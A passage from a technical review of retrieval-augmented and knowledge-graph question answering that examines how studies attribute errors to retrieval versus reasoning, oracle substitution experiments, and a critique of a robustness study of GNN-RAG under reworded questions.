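| STEM, WebQSP | 4.1% | 5.5% | 57% |
| XoG, WebQSP | 2.6% | 13.7% | 84% |
| XoG, CWQ | 4.9% | 30.7% | 86% |
| KET-RAG, HotpotQA | 27.6% | 5.4% | 16% |
| KET-RAG, MuSiQue | 56.0% | 20.4% | 27% |
| KET-RAG, 2Wiki | 55.0% | 13.6% | 20% |

XoG on WebQSP and KET-RAG on 2Wiki gave wrong answers without having retrieved the evidence on almost the same share of questions, 13.7% and 13.6%. These make up 84% of XoG's errors but only 20% of KET-RAG's, because the systems differ in how often the reader failed when it supposedly had the evidence, which was on 2.6% of all questions for XoG and 55% for KET-RAG. The main thing to explain is why this second kind of failure is about twenty times as common in one study as in the other.

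The error shares also omit the questions that a system got right without the evidence. STEM's retriever failed on 12.87% of the questions, but STEM still answered more than half of those correctly. El Khatib and Difallah sorted only the wrong answers, so one can't calculate $P(R)$ for XoG or apply the equation to it. If XoG had the evidence for 80% of the WebQSP questions, its reader failed on about 3% of those, compared with about 4% if it had the evidence for 60%.

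### Does the answer string count as evidence?

The definition for KET-RAG is the loosest of these. An answer string can appear in 10,000 tokens for reasons unrelated to the question. If the answer is "no", almost any text of that length contains it. If the answer is a city, it may appear only as someone else's birthplace.

On 2Wiki, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.1% of questions correctly when the context contained the answer string and, calculating from the published totals, about 28% when it didn't. The string made little difference, and by the calculation used for STEM, getting it into every context would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. Either the model was very bad at using evidence, or the string often appeared in contexts that didn't support the answer.

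Zarrinkia and colleagues ran a stricter check that helps separate these explanations. It requires the context to mention every entity needed to derive the answer, according to each benchmark's annotations. For the Jaws question, a context would have to mention Spielberg as well as Cincinnati. Coverage fell only slightly on HotpotQA, to 88.2%, but fell to 69.4% on MuSiQue and 66.0% on 2Wiki. Thus, for at least 15% of the 2Wiki questions, the context contained the answer string but lacked some entity needed to derive it.

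With the stricter check, reasoning errors made up 78.8% of the 8B model's errors on HotpotQA, 63.6% on MuSiQue and 58.0% on 2Wiki. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the shares were 70.9%, 60.2% and 46.5%. Reasoning errors are still the majority in five of the six cases, but by a much smaller margin than the original 73–84% suggests. Even this check is lenient, because it looks for names and not for the relations between them. A context could mention Jaws, Spielberg and Cincinnati without stating that Spielberg directed Jaws or was born in Cincinnati.

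Structured graphs have the same problem in a milder form. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of Elon Musk's sibling Kimbal. Following "sibling" and then "nationality" from Elon Musk leads to the United States, Canada and South Africa. Following "nationality" alone leads to the same correct answers, but they describe Elon rather than Kimbal. A check that looks only at the answer would accept either path.

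Their data suggest how common this is. They drew samples of 200 training questions from each benchmark, all with at least two paths to an answer, and ranked each question's paths by how closely the entities at the end matched the gold answers. The top-ranked path was the one in the benchmark's query for 71.3% of the WebQSP questions but only 22.2% of the CWQ questions. The samples contain only ambiguous questions, so the figures don't apply to the whole benchmarks. Still, a right answer on CWQ is a poor guide to whether the system followed the right path.

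The definition can change which retriever looks best. Gao and colleagues compared several systems on CWQ, including their own, RoP, which trains a language model to generate relation paths. Answer recall is the share of gold answers that appear among the retrieved entities. Path hit is the share of questions with at least one retrieved relation path that matches the benchmark's query.

| System | Answer recall | Path hit | F1 of final answers |
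|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | 75.6% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| DP | 73.4% | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| RoP | 74.0% | 76.2% | 62.8% |

GCR finds the most answers, and DP finds by far the most paths. DP's retriever therefore looks far better than GCR's if $R$ is defined by paths, but about the same if it is defined by answers. Neither measure predicts the final score, even though all three systems use GPT-4o to answer.

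DP's path hit is higher than its answer recall, even though a complete path always includes the answer, because path hit compares only the sequence of relations. If a system proposes "directed by" and then "place of birth" but the graph has no birthplace for Spielberg, the path counts as a hit without reaching any answer. Answer recall also falls if a system finds only some of several answers.

Even STEM's four-way table counts some subgraphs as "correct" evidence when part of the gold path is missing. Yu and colleagues report separately that STEM retrieved on average 73.7% of the gold path on WebQSP. This average would be at least 87.13% if the 87.13% of questions with "correct" evidence all had the whole path. A stricter criterion would move questions from the top row of the table to the bottom and raise the share of errors attributed to retrieval above 57.3%.

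The loose definition of $R$ therefore explains part of the disagreement, but not most of it. Defining $R$ by the bridging entities instead of the answer string lowers the 8B model's reasoning share by 5 to 22 points, but the gap between KET-RAG and XoG is about 60 to 70 points.

### Benchmarks, graphs and readers

The choice of benchmark does not fully explain why the share of errors made without the evidence differs between systems. STEM and XoG were both tested on WebQSP, where the share was 57% for STEM and 84% for XoG. XoG's share is nearly the same on WebQSP and CWQ, though its accuracy is 19 points lower on CWQ. The benchmark's role is harder to judge for KET-RAG, because no study here tested it on WebQSP or tested XoG on MuSiQue.

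The copy of the knowledge graph has a clearer effect. Like many others, Gao and colleagues use a small preprocessed piece of Freebase for each question, and some of these pieces don't contain the answer. When they left out the questions with missing answers, RoP's F1 rose from 62.8% to 71.4% on CWQ, but only from 81.9% to 83.2% on WebQSP. Counting knowledge gaps as retrieval errors will therefore make retrievers look worse on CWQ than on WebQSP, partly because of how the graph was preprocessed.

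A stronger reader should make fewer errors when it has the evidence, which would lower the reasoning share. With KET-RAG, replacing the 8B model with the 70B model does lower the share, from 84% to about 77% on HotpotQA, from 73% to 71% on MuSiQue and from 80% to about 71% on 2Wiki. But reader strength can't explain why XoG has so few reasoning errors, because in tests by El Khatib and Difallah, XoG scored slightly higher with Llama-3.3-70B than with its default model, GPT-3.5-Turbo.

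A more convincing explanation is how much work remains for the reader. KET-RAG's reader gets 10,000 tokens and has to find the relevant facts in them. XoG's language model has already discarded most relations and entities during the search, so only a few short chains remain. If the right answer is still among them, it is easy to pick out. The same language model may have made many mistakes during the search, but by this definition they all count as retrieval gaps.

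El Khatib and Difallah tested how often the language model kept the right first relation when selecting relations for WebQSP questions. On the complete graph, with only the relations attached to the topic entity as candidates, it kept the right one for 80.2% of the questions. The right relation should have been among the candidates nearly every time, so most of the failures on the other 19.8% were presumably bad choices by the model.

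Results with newer models support the same conclusion. Replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-5.5 raised XoG's accuracy on CWQ from 64.4% to 80.5%, a gain of 16.1 points. Selection errors had accounted for only 4.9 points, so at least 11 points of the gain came from questions whose errors had been counted as retrieval gaps, although the graph and the embedding model stayed the same. GPT-5.5 may have chosen better relations or simply known more of the answers. Either way, errors counted as retrieval gaps did not always require a better retriever to fix.

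El Khatib and Difallah attribute the gaps mainly to the embeddings that supply candidate entities, and they have good evidence for part of this. When they artificially degraded the first-hop candidate lists, the language model's choice of entity got worse at almost the same rate, which suggests that it usually picks the right entity when the list includes it. Turning off the embedding-based predictions also lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 83.7% to 76.2%. But the candidate-list test covers only the choice of entities, so it doesn't rule out that the language model chooses wrong relations.

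RoP falls between XoG and KET-RAG, though its published totals give only a lower bound on the share of errors at the reading step. RoP generated no path matching the benchmark's query for 23.8% of the CWQ questions, and its top answer was wrong for 34.7%. Even if it failed on every question without the right path, the remaining 10.9 points, or at least 31% of its errors, occurred with the right relation path. The same calculation gives at least 19% for WebQSP. Both bounds are higher than XoG's reasoning shares of 14% and 16%, though some of the RoP errors counted here may be knowledge gaps, for the reason given above.

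Irrelevant evidence complicates the comparison further. SubgraphRAG, another system in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, has the same answer recall on CWQ as RoP, 74.0%, but only 2.0% of the entities it retrieves are correct answers, against 25.0% for RoP. Both systems pass their evidence to GPT-4o, and RoP's Hits@1 is 65.3% against 60.7% for SubgraphRAG. Since the reader is the same, the more natural explanation for this difference is that SubgraphRAG's retriever gives GPT-4o much more to sift through. Sorting errors by answer recall would instead attribute the difference to reasoning, because the two retrievers have the same recall.

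### Changing one step to check the count

The counts show that having the evidence is associated with answering correctly, but not how many wrong answers the missing evidence caused. STEM's 95% and 57% come from different sets of questions, and the questions without the evidence may have been harder in other ways. Measuring what retrieval or reasoning contributes requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

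Zarrinkia and colleagues changed the reader's prompt and kept the retrieved text the same. They told the model to write the question as a simple SPARQL query, trace each variable through the context, and then answer, all in one response. The query serves only as a plan and is never run. The 8B model's accuracy rose by 3.6 points on HotpotQA, 5.2 on MuSiQue and 14.2 on 2Wiki, and the 70B model's by 2.2, 8.6 and 12.2.

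Because the evidence was identical, these gains must come from the reading step. They don't depend on SPARQL. A prompt that asked for ordinary sub-questions worked better for the 8B model on all three benchmarks, and raised its accuracy on 2Wiki from 31.4% to 52.6%. The 70B model did better with SPARQL. Splitting the question up seems to be what helps, and the smaller model may have had trouble with SPARQL's syntax.

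Many of the original "reasoning failures" were refusals. On MuSiQue, the 8B model originally answered "I don't know" to 52.0% of the questions. The SPARQL prompt reduced this to 20.6%, but accuracy rose by only 5.2 points, and the share of questions with a definite wrong answer rose from 24% to 51%. Evidently, the model could not have answered most of the refused questions correctly if pushed to answer.

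The second change was to shorten the context. Starting from the entities named in the question, a program walks up to three hops through the extracted graph and keeps the material nearest to them, reducing about 10,000 tokens to 4,000. If the amount of text were the main problem, this should help everywhere. It had mixed effects:

- For the 8B model, compression lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on average with the original prompt, and raised it by 6.0 points with the SPARQL prompt.
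- For the 70B model, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points with the original prompt and lowered it by 1.1 points with the SPARQL prompt.

Compression can also remove evidence, so it changes both retrieval and reading, and its effect is harder to interpret than that of the SPARQL prompt. Zarrinkia and colleagues repeated both changes on another system, LightRAG. The prompt helped there too, but compression lowered accuracy in most cases.

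The largest improvement came from combining the changes. The system used the compressed context, chose a prompt with a classifier that identified the question type, and tried the other prompt if the first led to a refusal. The 8B model then reached 79.8% on HotpotQA, 35.6% on MuSiQue and 64.8% on 2Wiki. The 2Wiki result is more than double the original accuracy, with no new search, which is strong evidence that reading was a bottleneck there, even if the presence of the answer string is a poor definition of successful retrieval. On MuSiQue the gain was 12 points, but about 64% of the questions remained wrong, and the experiment does not show how many of those lacked evidence without the string check detecting it.

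STEM's search relies partly on a neural network that marks which entities in the graph are likely to matter. In a comparable test of retrieval, removing these marks reduced the average share of the gold path that STEM retrieved by 8.6 points on WebQSP and 10.6 points on CWQ. Hits@1 fell by 4.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. Accuracy therefore fell almost as much as coverage on CWQ, but only about half as much on WebQSP. The 57% retrieval share from the four-way table applies only to WebQSP, and the share for CWQ could well be higher.

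Wu and colleagues also tested their model with retrieval turned off. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model normally answers from the paths it finds in Freebase, and scored 87.1% on WebQSP and 65.6% on CWQ. Without any paths, it scored 76.6% and 56.5%. Retrieval therefore added about 10 points on each benchmark, much less than one would expect for a system designed to answer from the graph. The comparison doesn't show which step caused the remaining 12.9 points of error on WebQSP with retrieval on. A fact may be missing for some of those questions. For others, the answer may be present without a usable path to it, or the model may have failed to use good evidence.

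## Giving a system the correct output of one stage

Sorting wrong answers shows which ones lacked evidence, but some of those would have been wrong even with it. Oracle substitution tests this directly. The researcher replaces one stage's output with the gold output, leaves the later stages alone, and runs the test set again. The replacement can be the gold entity, relation, subgraph or query. If accuracy is $A$ with the system's own output and $A_s$ with the gold output of stage $s$, the gain

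$$\Delta_s = A_s - A$$

is what the mistakes of stage $s$ cost in the system as it stands. It is also a ceiling on what a better version of that stage could add.

### A pipeline with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a pipeline links the entity, retrieves a subgraph and reads the answer from it. The linker finds the right entity for 80% of the questions. Given the right entity, the retriever collects the needed facts 75% of the time. Given those facts, the reader answers correctly 80% of the time. If the stages fail independently and the system never answers correctly by luck or from memory, its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80, or 48%.

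| Stages corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Linking | 60% |
| Retrieval | 64% |
| Reading | 60% |
| Linking and retrieval | 80% |
| Linking and reading | 75% |
| Retrieval and reading | 80% |
| All three | 100% |

Correcting retrieval here means that the retriever never fails when it starts from the right entity. This correction doesn't fix questions for which the linker chose the wrong entity.

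Correcting the linker's output adds 12 points if the researcher does it first and 20 points if it comes last. The three gains from correcting one stage alone add up to 40 points, but the system has 52 points of error. The other 12 points are questions on which at least two stages fail, so no single correction helps. Averaging each stage's gain over all six possible orders gives 15.8 points for linking, 20.3 for retrieval and 15.8 for reading, which add up to 52 after rounding. However, a team that plans to improve only the linker should use the 12-point gain from correcting linking alone.

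A gold subgraph starts from the right entity, so supplying it also replaces the linker. Doing so would raise accuracy from 48% to 80%, but attributing all 32 points to retrieval would include the linker's mistakes. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026), which links names in historical texts to Wikidata, avoids this problem with a narrower oracle that substitutes the correct entry only if it was already among the linker's candidates. Accuracy rose by 7.7 to 23.3 points across seven test sets, entirely from choosing better among the candidates.

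Gold evidence also contains less irrelevant material than anything a retriever returns. For the Jaws question, it consists of just the two needed triples. Part of the gain therefore comes from the reader not having to filter out irrelevant triples, so a retriever that found every needed fact but also returned irrelevant ones would not deliver the whole gain. Researchers can check this by adding irrelevant triples to the gold subgraph.

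### The order problem in real systems

*Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (Mohr, Dujany and Freitas, 2026) tests two corrections separately and together. The system chooses relations and classes, attaches the entities and values, and then assembles a SPARQL query. An optional refinement step examines the query and its results, and rewrites the instructions for whichever stage seems to be at fault. The F1 scores below are for LC-QuAD 2.0, a benchmark of complex questions.

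| Entities | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own | 64.91% | 68.24% |
| Gold | 71.38% | 74.12% |

Gold entities add 6.47 points without refinement and 5.88 points with it. This slight drop differs from the invented pipeline, where a correction gained more once the other stages were fixed. A plausible reason is that refinement already repairs some wrong entities, leaving fewer for the gold ones to fix. The 0.59-point difference may also be noise, since the 95% interval for the 6.47-point gain runs from 5.03 to 7.90.

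*WorldFact-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for checking images against facts about the world, shows the same pattern as the invented example. An agent scored 18.46% unaided. Supplying the gold entity, attribute and evidence one at a time added 5.2, 13.5 and 31.6 points, which sum to 50.2 before rounding. Supplying all three together added 56.4 points. On one category of question, supplying the gold entity alone lowered the score from 25.29% to 22.64%. A drop like this shows only that the later stages made worse use of the correct entities, not that the system's own entities were better.

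Comparing each stage's output with its label penalizes valid paths and queries that the benchmark doesn't list. Oracle substitution has an advantage here. If a system already answers correctly from an unlisted path, substituting the gold path gains nothing, which correctly shows that the supposed error did not hurt the answer. Agreement with the labels can also improve more than the answers do. Mohr and colleagues compared two versions of their system on 1,847 LC-QuAD 2.0 questions for which both had the right entities and query structure. A better search for relations and classes raised agreement with the labels by 11.1 points, but F1 by only 5.9.

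Supplying a gold path can distort a test when other paths are also valid. If a question has several answers and the gold path leads to only some of them, the gold evidence may contain less than the retriever had found.

### Gold entities on WebQSP and CWQ

Published work most often substitutes gold entities, because the benchmarks' queries already contain them. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) reports F1 scores with and without gold entities for its own system, AMAR, and an earlier one, ChatKBQA. In both systems, a fine-tuned language model writes a logical form, and a program then matches the names in it to Freebase.

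| System and benchmark | Own linking | Gold entities | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAR, WebQSP | 81.2% | 84.1% | 2.9 |
| ChatKBQA, WebQSP | 79.8% | 83.5% | 3.7 |
| AMAR, CWQ | 78.5% | 82.0% | 3.5 |
| ChatKBQA, CWQ | 77.8% | 81.3% | 3.5 |

Perfect linking removes 15–18% of the missing F1 in these four cases. It also removes 18% for Mohr and colleagues' system without refinement, although that system's gain in points is about twice as large. Most of the loss in all three systems comes from later stages.

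AMAR gains little from gold entities partly because later steps make up for the linker's omissions, so the small gain doesn't show that the linker is good. The ten best candidates from AMAR's entity search include only about 80% of the gold entities on each benchmark, but its language model can write a name that isn't on the list, and the program compares that name with the names of all the entities in the graph. A system that could only start from the listed candidates would probably gain much more from gold entities.

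Comparisons between systems are also unreliable if only one of them is given gold entities. With gold entities, RoG, a system that plans relation paths before retrieving them, has a Hits@1 of 85.7% on WebQSP, and AMAR has 87.0%. AMAR's score drops to 84.3%, below RoG's, when it does its own entity linking.

A realistic improvement in entity linking raises scores less than a perfect linker would. *Beyond Seen Data* (2025) describes a system that uses likely relations to help find the entity names in a question. Using relations this way added 1.9 points of F1 on WebQSP and 3.2 on GrailQA, a benchmark with harder names.

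### GrailQA and its difficult names

Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, built GrailQA to test whether systems can handle questions unlike those they trained on. A program generated queries over Freebase, and graduate students kept those that a real person might plausibly ask and wrote a question for each. Crowd workers then paraphrased the questions. The result is 64,331 questions with up to four relations, some of which also ask for a count, a comparison or a maximum. The validation and test questions fall into three groups:

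- A quarter resemble the training questions (i.i.d.).
- A quarter combine relations from the training questions in new ways (compositional).
- Half come from subject areas that are absent from training (zero-shot).

To make linking realistic, Gu and colleagues collected the names that web pages use for each entity and put them into the questions. In the question "What is the belief of Mo?", "Mo" means the Mo religion, but their linker matched it to Missouri, the most popular entity with that name. The linker found 77.0% of the entities, and 68.0% of the links it made were correct.

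Gu and colleagues used gold entities when they tested how well their models coped with changes in wording, so that linking errors would not affect the comparison. They did not do this for their main results, but their error counts allow a rough estimate of what perfect linking would gain. Their best model wrote the correct query for 50.6% of the questions, and linking accounted for 33 of the 100 errors they read. At that rate, linking errors would affect about 16% of the whole test set. If, with perfect linking, the model answered those questions as accurately as the rest, it would get about 60% of them right, raising its overall score by about 10 points. A sample of 100 errors is small, so both the 16% and the 10-point gain could be off by several points.

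Linking remains a problem in newer systems. In *Which bird does not have wings* (2026), it accounts for 25.67% of a system's errors on GrailQA, while 54.07% involve the wrong query structure. The second category is identified by comparing each query with the gold one, so it may include some harmless differences.

*GAPD* (2026) lists an agent that reaches an F1 of 73.5% on GrailQA with GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 58.0% for the best model of Gu and colleagues. The agent does better on the zero-shot questions (79.6%) than on the i.i.d. ones (64.3%), the reverse of the 2020 results. It is prompted rather than trained on the benchmark, so the three groups don't reliably indicate how hard a question is for it.

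### When the reader already knows the answer

TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, ran five retrievers on 96 questions about a small graph (2,839 triples) from PathQuestion, a benchmark of multi-hop questions. The questions follow the template "how are X and Y related?" Two of the retrievers expand the graph in the same way, but one starts from the gold entities and the other from entities that a language model extracts from the question. The difference between their scores would show how much linking errors lower the score, but the published results pool all five retrievers, so they don't give this difference.

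The pooled results show why an oracle gain can understate retrieval failures. The published totals imply that the subgraph contained every entity in the gold answer in about 72% of the 480 runs, while the reader, Mistral Small 3.2, answered about 87% correctly. Part of this gap is due to scoring, which gave the reader credit for naming just one correct answer entity. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues attribute many of the correct answers given without full evidence to the model's memory.

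They also grouped the runs by how many of the entities named in the question were in the subgraph:

| Question entities retrieved | Gold answer fully in subgraph | Reader correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 44.3% | 77.1% |
| At least half, but not all | 45.5% | 84.2% |
| All | 98.4% | 91.4% |

Between the first and last rows, coverage of the answer rises by 54 points but accuracy rises by only 14. Gold evidence can't improve the score on a question that the reader already answers correctly from memory. Oracle substitution therefore measures how often a retrieval failure causes a wrong answer, which can be much less often than retrieval fails. The exact sizes of these gaps matter less because the questions are artificial and each appears five times.

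### The right article as a partial oracle

A substitution can also narrow the search without supplying the exact facts. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) did this with 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles about Latin American culture, each with one four-option multiple-choice question. A language model converted the articles into triples, so each fact was available as text and, unless the conversion lost it, as part of a graph.

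They compared three retrieval methods with the same small reader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Text retrieval supplies five passages, and top-k triple retrieval supplies the triples most similar to the question. G-Retriever selects a connected subgraph and passes it to the reader both as text and as a vector from a trained graph encoder. In the oracle test, each method could search only the article the question came from.

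| Method | Full search | Correct article only | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 93.38% | 96.72% | 50% |
| Top-k triples | 75.60% | 77.84% | 9% |
| G-Retriever | 89.71% | 90.27% | 5% |

Starting the search in the right article eliminates half of the errors with text retrieval, but G-Retriever gains only 0.56 points, less than the variation between its training runs. Poulenard and colleagues conclude that G-Retriever's remaining errors come from facts lost when the model converted the articles into triples. The articles evidently contain most of the answers, because the same reader scores 96.72% using their text.

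A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers rebuilt the graph after giving the extracting model hints, drawn from the questions and answer options, about which entities and relations to look for. G-Retriever's accuracy rose by 1.7 points to 91.41%, three times its gain from the correct article. No deployed system could use such a graph, because building it requires knowing the questions in advance.

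But the oracle supplies only the right article, so G-Retriever still has to find the relevant part of the article's graph, and the reader still has to use it. Lost facts also can't explain why top-k triples scores 12 points lower than G-Retriever, since both draw on the same articles' triples. The trained encoder seems to account for much of that difference. When Poulenard and colleagues removed it and gave the reader G-Retriever's subgraphs only as text, accuracy in the full search was 73.10%, compared with 89.71% with the encoder. Some of G-Retriever's remaining errors could therefore be failures to use triples that are present.

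The gain may also be small partly because the encoder was trained on subgraphs retrieved from the full graph. These can include triples from unrelated articles, and an encoder trained on such noisy evidence may not benefit much from cleaner evidence. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to mark the triples that answer each question, give the reader exactly those triples, and count the questions for which the graph has none.

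## Damaging or freezing one stage at a time

Giving a system the correct output of one stage shows how much that stage's mistakes lower accuracy. Researchers also damage one input on purpose, or freeze one stage's output while changing something else. The system answers each question before and after the change, and the correct answer stays the same. This paired intervention avoids a weakness of sorting wrong answers, which is that questions with and without evidence may differ in difficulty.

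The difference in score measures the effect of the change only if nothing else differed between the two runs. This is hard to ensure because rerunning a pipeline can replace parts that the researcher meant to keep. Damaging a part shows how much the system depends on it, not whether it was at fault. If someone deletes Spielberg's birthplace from the knowledge base, even a perfect system can no longer find the answer to the Jaws question there.

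### Three runs of GNN-RAG

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, reword questions and ask which stage of a system fails as a result. Their main subject is GNN-RAG, which Mavromatis and Karypis (2024) presented in *GNN-RAG*. It has four stages:

1. A linking tool, ELQ in this experiment, finds the topic entities.
2. Personalised PageRank builds the subgraph. It simulates a random walk that keeps returning to the topic entities, and keeps the 2,000 entities that the walk visits most.
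3. A graph neural network scores every entity in the subgraph as a possible answer.
4. A language model reads the shortest paths from the topic entities to the best candidates and writes the answer.

The network in the third stage works by passing messages along the links of the subgraph. In round $l$, it updates the vector $h_v$ that represents entity $v$:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \psi\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\; \sum_{v' \in \mathcal{N}_v} \omega(q,r)\, m_{vv'}^{(l)}\Big).$$

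Here $\mathcal{N}_v$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $m_{vv'}$ is the message from neighbour $v'$, and $\omega(q,r)$ measures how relevant the linking relation $r$ is to the question $q$. The function $\psi$ combines the old vector with the messages. For the Jaws question, the first round carries information from Jaws to Spielberg and the second from Spielberg to Cincinnati.

Kumar and Mishra use a language model to write two main kinds of rewording. A restructured question reverses the order of the hops, adds a true but unnecessary condition on an intermediate entity, or replaces that entity with an alias. A synonym swap changes only the words for the relation, for example from "played" to "portrayed" in a question about a film role. Kumar and Mishra check each rewording for fluency and similar meaning, and run queries on Freebase to confirm that the answer is unchanged.

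They then compare three runs. In the first, the original question goes through the whole system, which gives the score $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{clean}}$. In the second, the reworded question goes through the whole system, which gives $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{pert}}$. The third gives the network the reworded question but the original subgraph, and its score is $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{fast}}$. The total fall splits into two parts:

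$$\delta_{\text{SG}} = \mathrm{EM}_{\text{fast}} - \mathrm{EM}_{\text{pert}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{DEC}} = \mathrm{EM}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{EM}_{\text{fast}}.$$

They attribute the first part of the loss to the subgraph and the second to the network's processing of the question.

| Benchmark and rewording | $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{clean}}$ | $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{fast}}$ | $\mathrm{EM}_{\text{pert}}$ |
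|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, restructured | 52.9% | 52.76% | 0.68% |
| CWQ, synonym swap | 52.9% | 51.69% | 20.31% |
| WebQSP, restructured | 74.3% | 69.74% | 0.49% |
| WebQSP, synonym swap | 74.3% | 70.59% | 50.95% |

On the restructured CWQ questions, exact match falls by 52.22 points. Restoring the original subgraph recovers 52.08 of them, so by the formulas, subgraph construction accounts for over 99% of the loss. These scores probably don't involve the fourth-stage language model, because the 52.9% matches the score that Mavromatis and Karypis report for the graph network alone. Adding the language model raises that score to 61.7%.

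### An answer can be present but unreachable

Kumar and Mishra report that 74% of the CWQ subgraphs contained the gold answer, even though the system got only 0.68% of the restructured questions right. They explain that an answer can be present in a subgraph without being reachable. For example, the subgraph for the Jaws question might include Cincinnati only because another film in the subgraph was set there. No path through Spielberg would then connect Cincinnati to Jaws, so the network would have no good basis for ranking it above any other city.

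In one of their examples, the system found Guam when asked "What countries in the Chamorro Time Zone are in Oceania?" When the question was lightly reworded and run with a retrieval method that does use the question's wording, the subgraph shrank from 6,412 triples to 89. It still contained Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, but with too few links for messages to reach them, and the system answered wrongly.

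This distinction is similar to the one between answer coverage and path coverage, but it also depends on what the system can do with the subgraph. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out that a system can fail to reach an answer that is in the knowledge graph because its search stops after a fixed number of hops or discards the right branch.

For the restructured CWQ questions, Kumar and Mishra count 24 correct answers, 919 questions whose answer was absent and 2,588 whose answer was "present but unreachable". The last group contains every question answered incorrectly for which they count the gold entity as present, whether the path was missing or the network had the path and returned a different entity. The count therefore can't show that unreachable answers caused the collapse.

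### What else could cause a fall of 52 points

The subgraphs seem to have changed too little to explain so large a fall. Kumar and Mishra report that the linker's top entity stayed the same for 97.5% of the questions, and that the old and new subgraphs had an average triple overlap of 0.885, which is the number of shared triples divided by the number of distinct triples across the two subgraphs. Two subgraphs of equal size with this overlap share about 94% of their triples. Even if all the change was in questions that the system used to get right, the average overlap for those questions would be about 0.78.

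They argue that the PageRank walk stays tied to the original order of the hops and so leaves out the path that the restructured question needs. But the walk starts from the topic entities and doesn't use the question's wording, so it doesn't depend on any order of hops. The original subgraph comes from the same kind of walk, and the network scores 52.76% on the same restructured questions when it uses that subgraph.

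A detail in the paper's limitations suggests that the wording was not the main cause. The restructured CWQ set kept the original question whenever a rewording failed the quality checks, which happened for 13.4% of the set, or about 470 questions. At its usual accuracy of 52.9%, the system should have answered about 250 of these correctly, or 7% of the whole set, but it got only 24 right across the whole set. Its accuracy on the unchanged questions was therefore at most about 5%, a drop that rewording can't have caused.

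The appendices point to the way the experiment rebuilt the subgraphs. Kumar and Mishra tested the restructured CWQ questions with several subgraphs and the same trained network:

| Subgraph | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The original one | 52.76% |
| Rebuilt with PageRank from the gold entities | 30.25% |
| Rebuilt with PageRank from the linker's entities | 15.38% |
| Main experiment, also PageRank from the linker's entities | 0.68% |

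The first drop is 22.5 points. PageRank from the gold entities can't depend on the wording, so this loss must come from the rebuilding, perhaps from different settings or a different copy of Freebase. Using the linker's entities causes the next drop, of 14.9 points. That loss should affect the original questions too, because the linker found a gold entity for only 57.4% of them, against 57.8% of the restructured ones. The last drop, of 14.7 points, is between two runs with the same description, and nothing in the design explains it.

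In the original GNN-RAG, Mavromatis and Karypis build subgraphs from topic entities that the benchmarks supply. The third run probably restored subgraphs of this kind, while the second used the entity linker ELQ. Kumar and Mishra report, in their discussion of the synonym swaps, an overlap of only 0.041 between subgraphs built from gold entities and those built from the linker's entities. The 0.885 may therefore come from comparing two linker-built subgraphs. If so, restoring the original subgraph replaced nearly all the evidence, and much of the gain came from better entities.

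According to an appendix, the 74% figure describes the original subgraphs, on the assumption that rewording left them unchanged, so it doesn't show how many subgraphs in the 0.68% run contained the answer.

Scores also collapsed on other rewordings, including ones that leave the chain of hops unchanged. On CWQ, questions switched between active and passive voice scored 0.51%, and questions with minor wording changes scored 0.57%. When the subgraphs were rebuilt from the gold entities, all five kinds of rewording, including the restructured questions, scored between 30.2% and 31.0%. This suggests that the type of rewording made almost no difference with the rebuilt subgraphs.

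The best check comes from MetaQA, a set of film questions with its own small knowledge graph, where Kumar and Mishra ran the unchanged questions through a rebuilt pipeline. With the dataset's own subgraphs, the network got 95.88% of the original three-hop questions right and 88.97% of the restructured ones. With rebuilt subgraphs and gold entities, it got only 30.69% of the original questions right, and restructuring them lowered that by a further 0.46 points.

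Applying the CWQ formula to MetaQA would compare 88.97% with the rebuilt pipeline's 30.23% and attribute the 58.7-point difference to subgraph failure caused by rewording. Comparing two scores from the rebuilt pipeline shows a loss of half a point. Kumar and Mishra warn that scores from the rebuilt MetaQA pipeline are comparable only with each other, but the CWQ result relies on the kind of comparison they warn against. They interpret the MetaQA result as evidence against PageRank, since MetaQA's subgraphs come from expanding the neighbourhood of the topic entity. The result is at least as good evidence that rebuilding subgraphs can by itself greatly lower a score.

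Most of the 52 points therefore probably come from replacing the original subgraphs, and only a small part from rewording the questions. Running the original CWQ questions through the rebuilt pipeline would settle this. The 52.76% result is sounder because that run kept the subgraph and changed only the question. It shows that rewording has little effect on the network's performance on CWQ. A second network, NSM, also lost under one point on CWQ, but it lost 10.9 on WebQSP.

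Several other systems also coped with reworded questions. EPR-KGQA, which retrieves evidence by matching patterns of relations, got 59.2% of the restructured CWQ questions right. GMT-KBQA, which writes a logical form, fell from 36.9% to 31.9% when questions were reordered. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) reports that paraphrases lowered its own system's F1 by 2.8% and that of the agent Think-on-Graph by 6.1%. These results confirm that rewording needn't reduce performance drastically, but they don't isolate the effect of PageRank, because the systems differ from GNN-RAG in much more than how they build a subgraph.

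ExplaiGNN is an exception. It uses Wikidata to answer questions in a conversation, and its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 9.8% on restructured questions. Kumar and Mishra attribute this to errors in one turn affecting the evidence for later turns. That seems plausible, but ExplaiGNN's task is different enough that we can infer little about GNN-RAG from this result.

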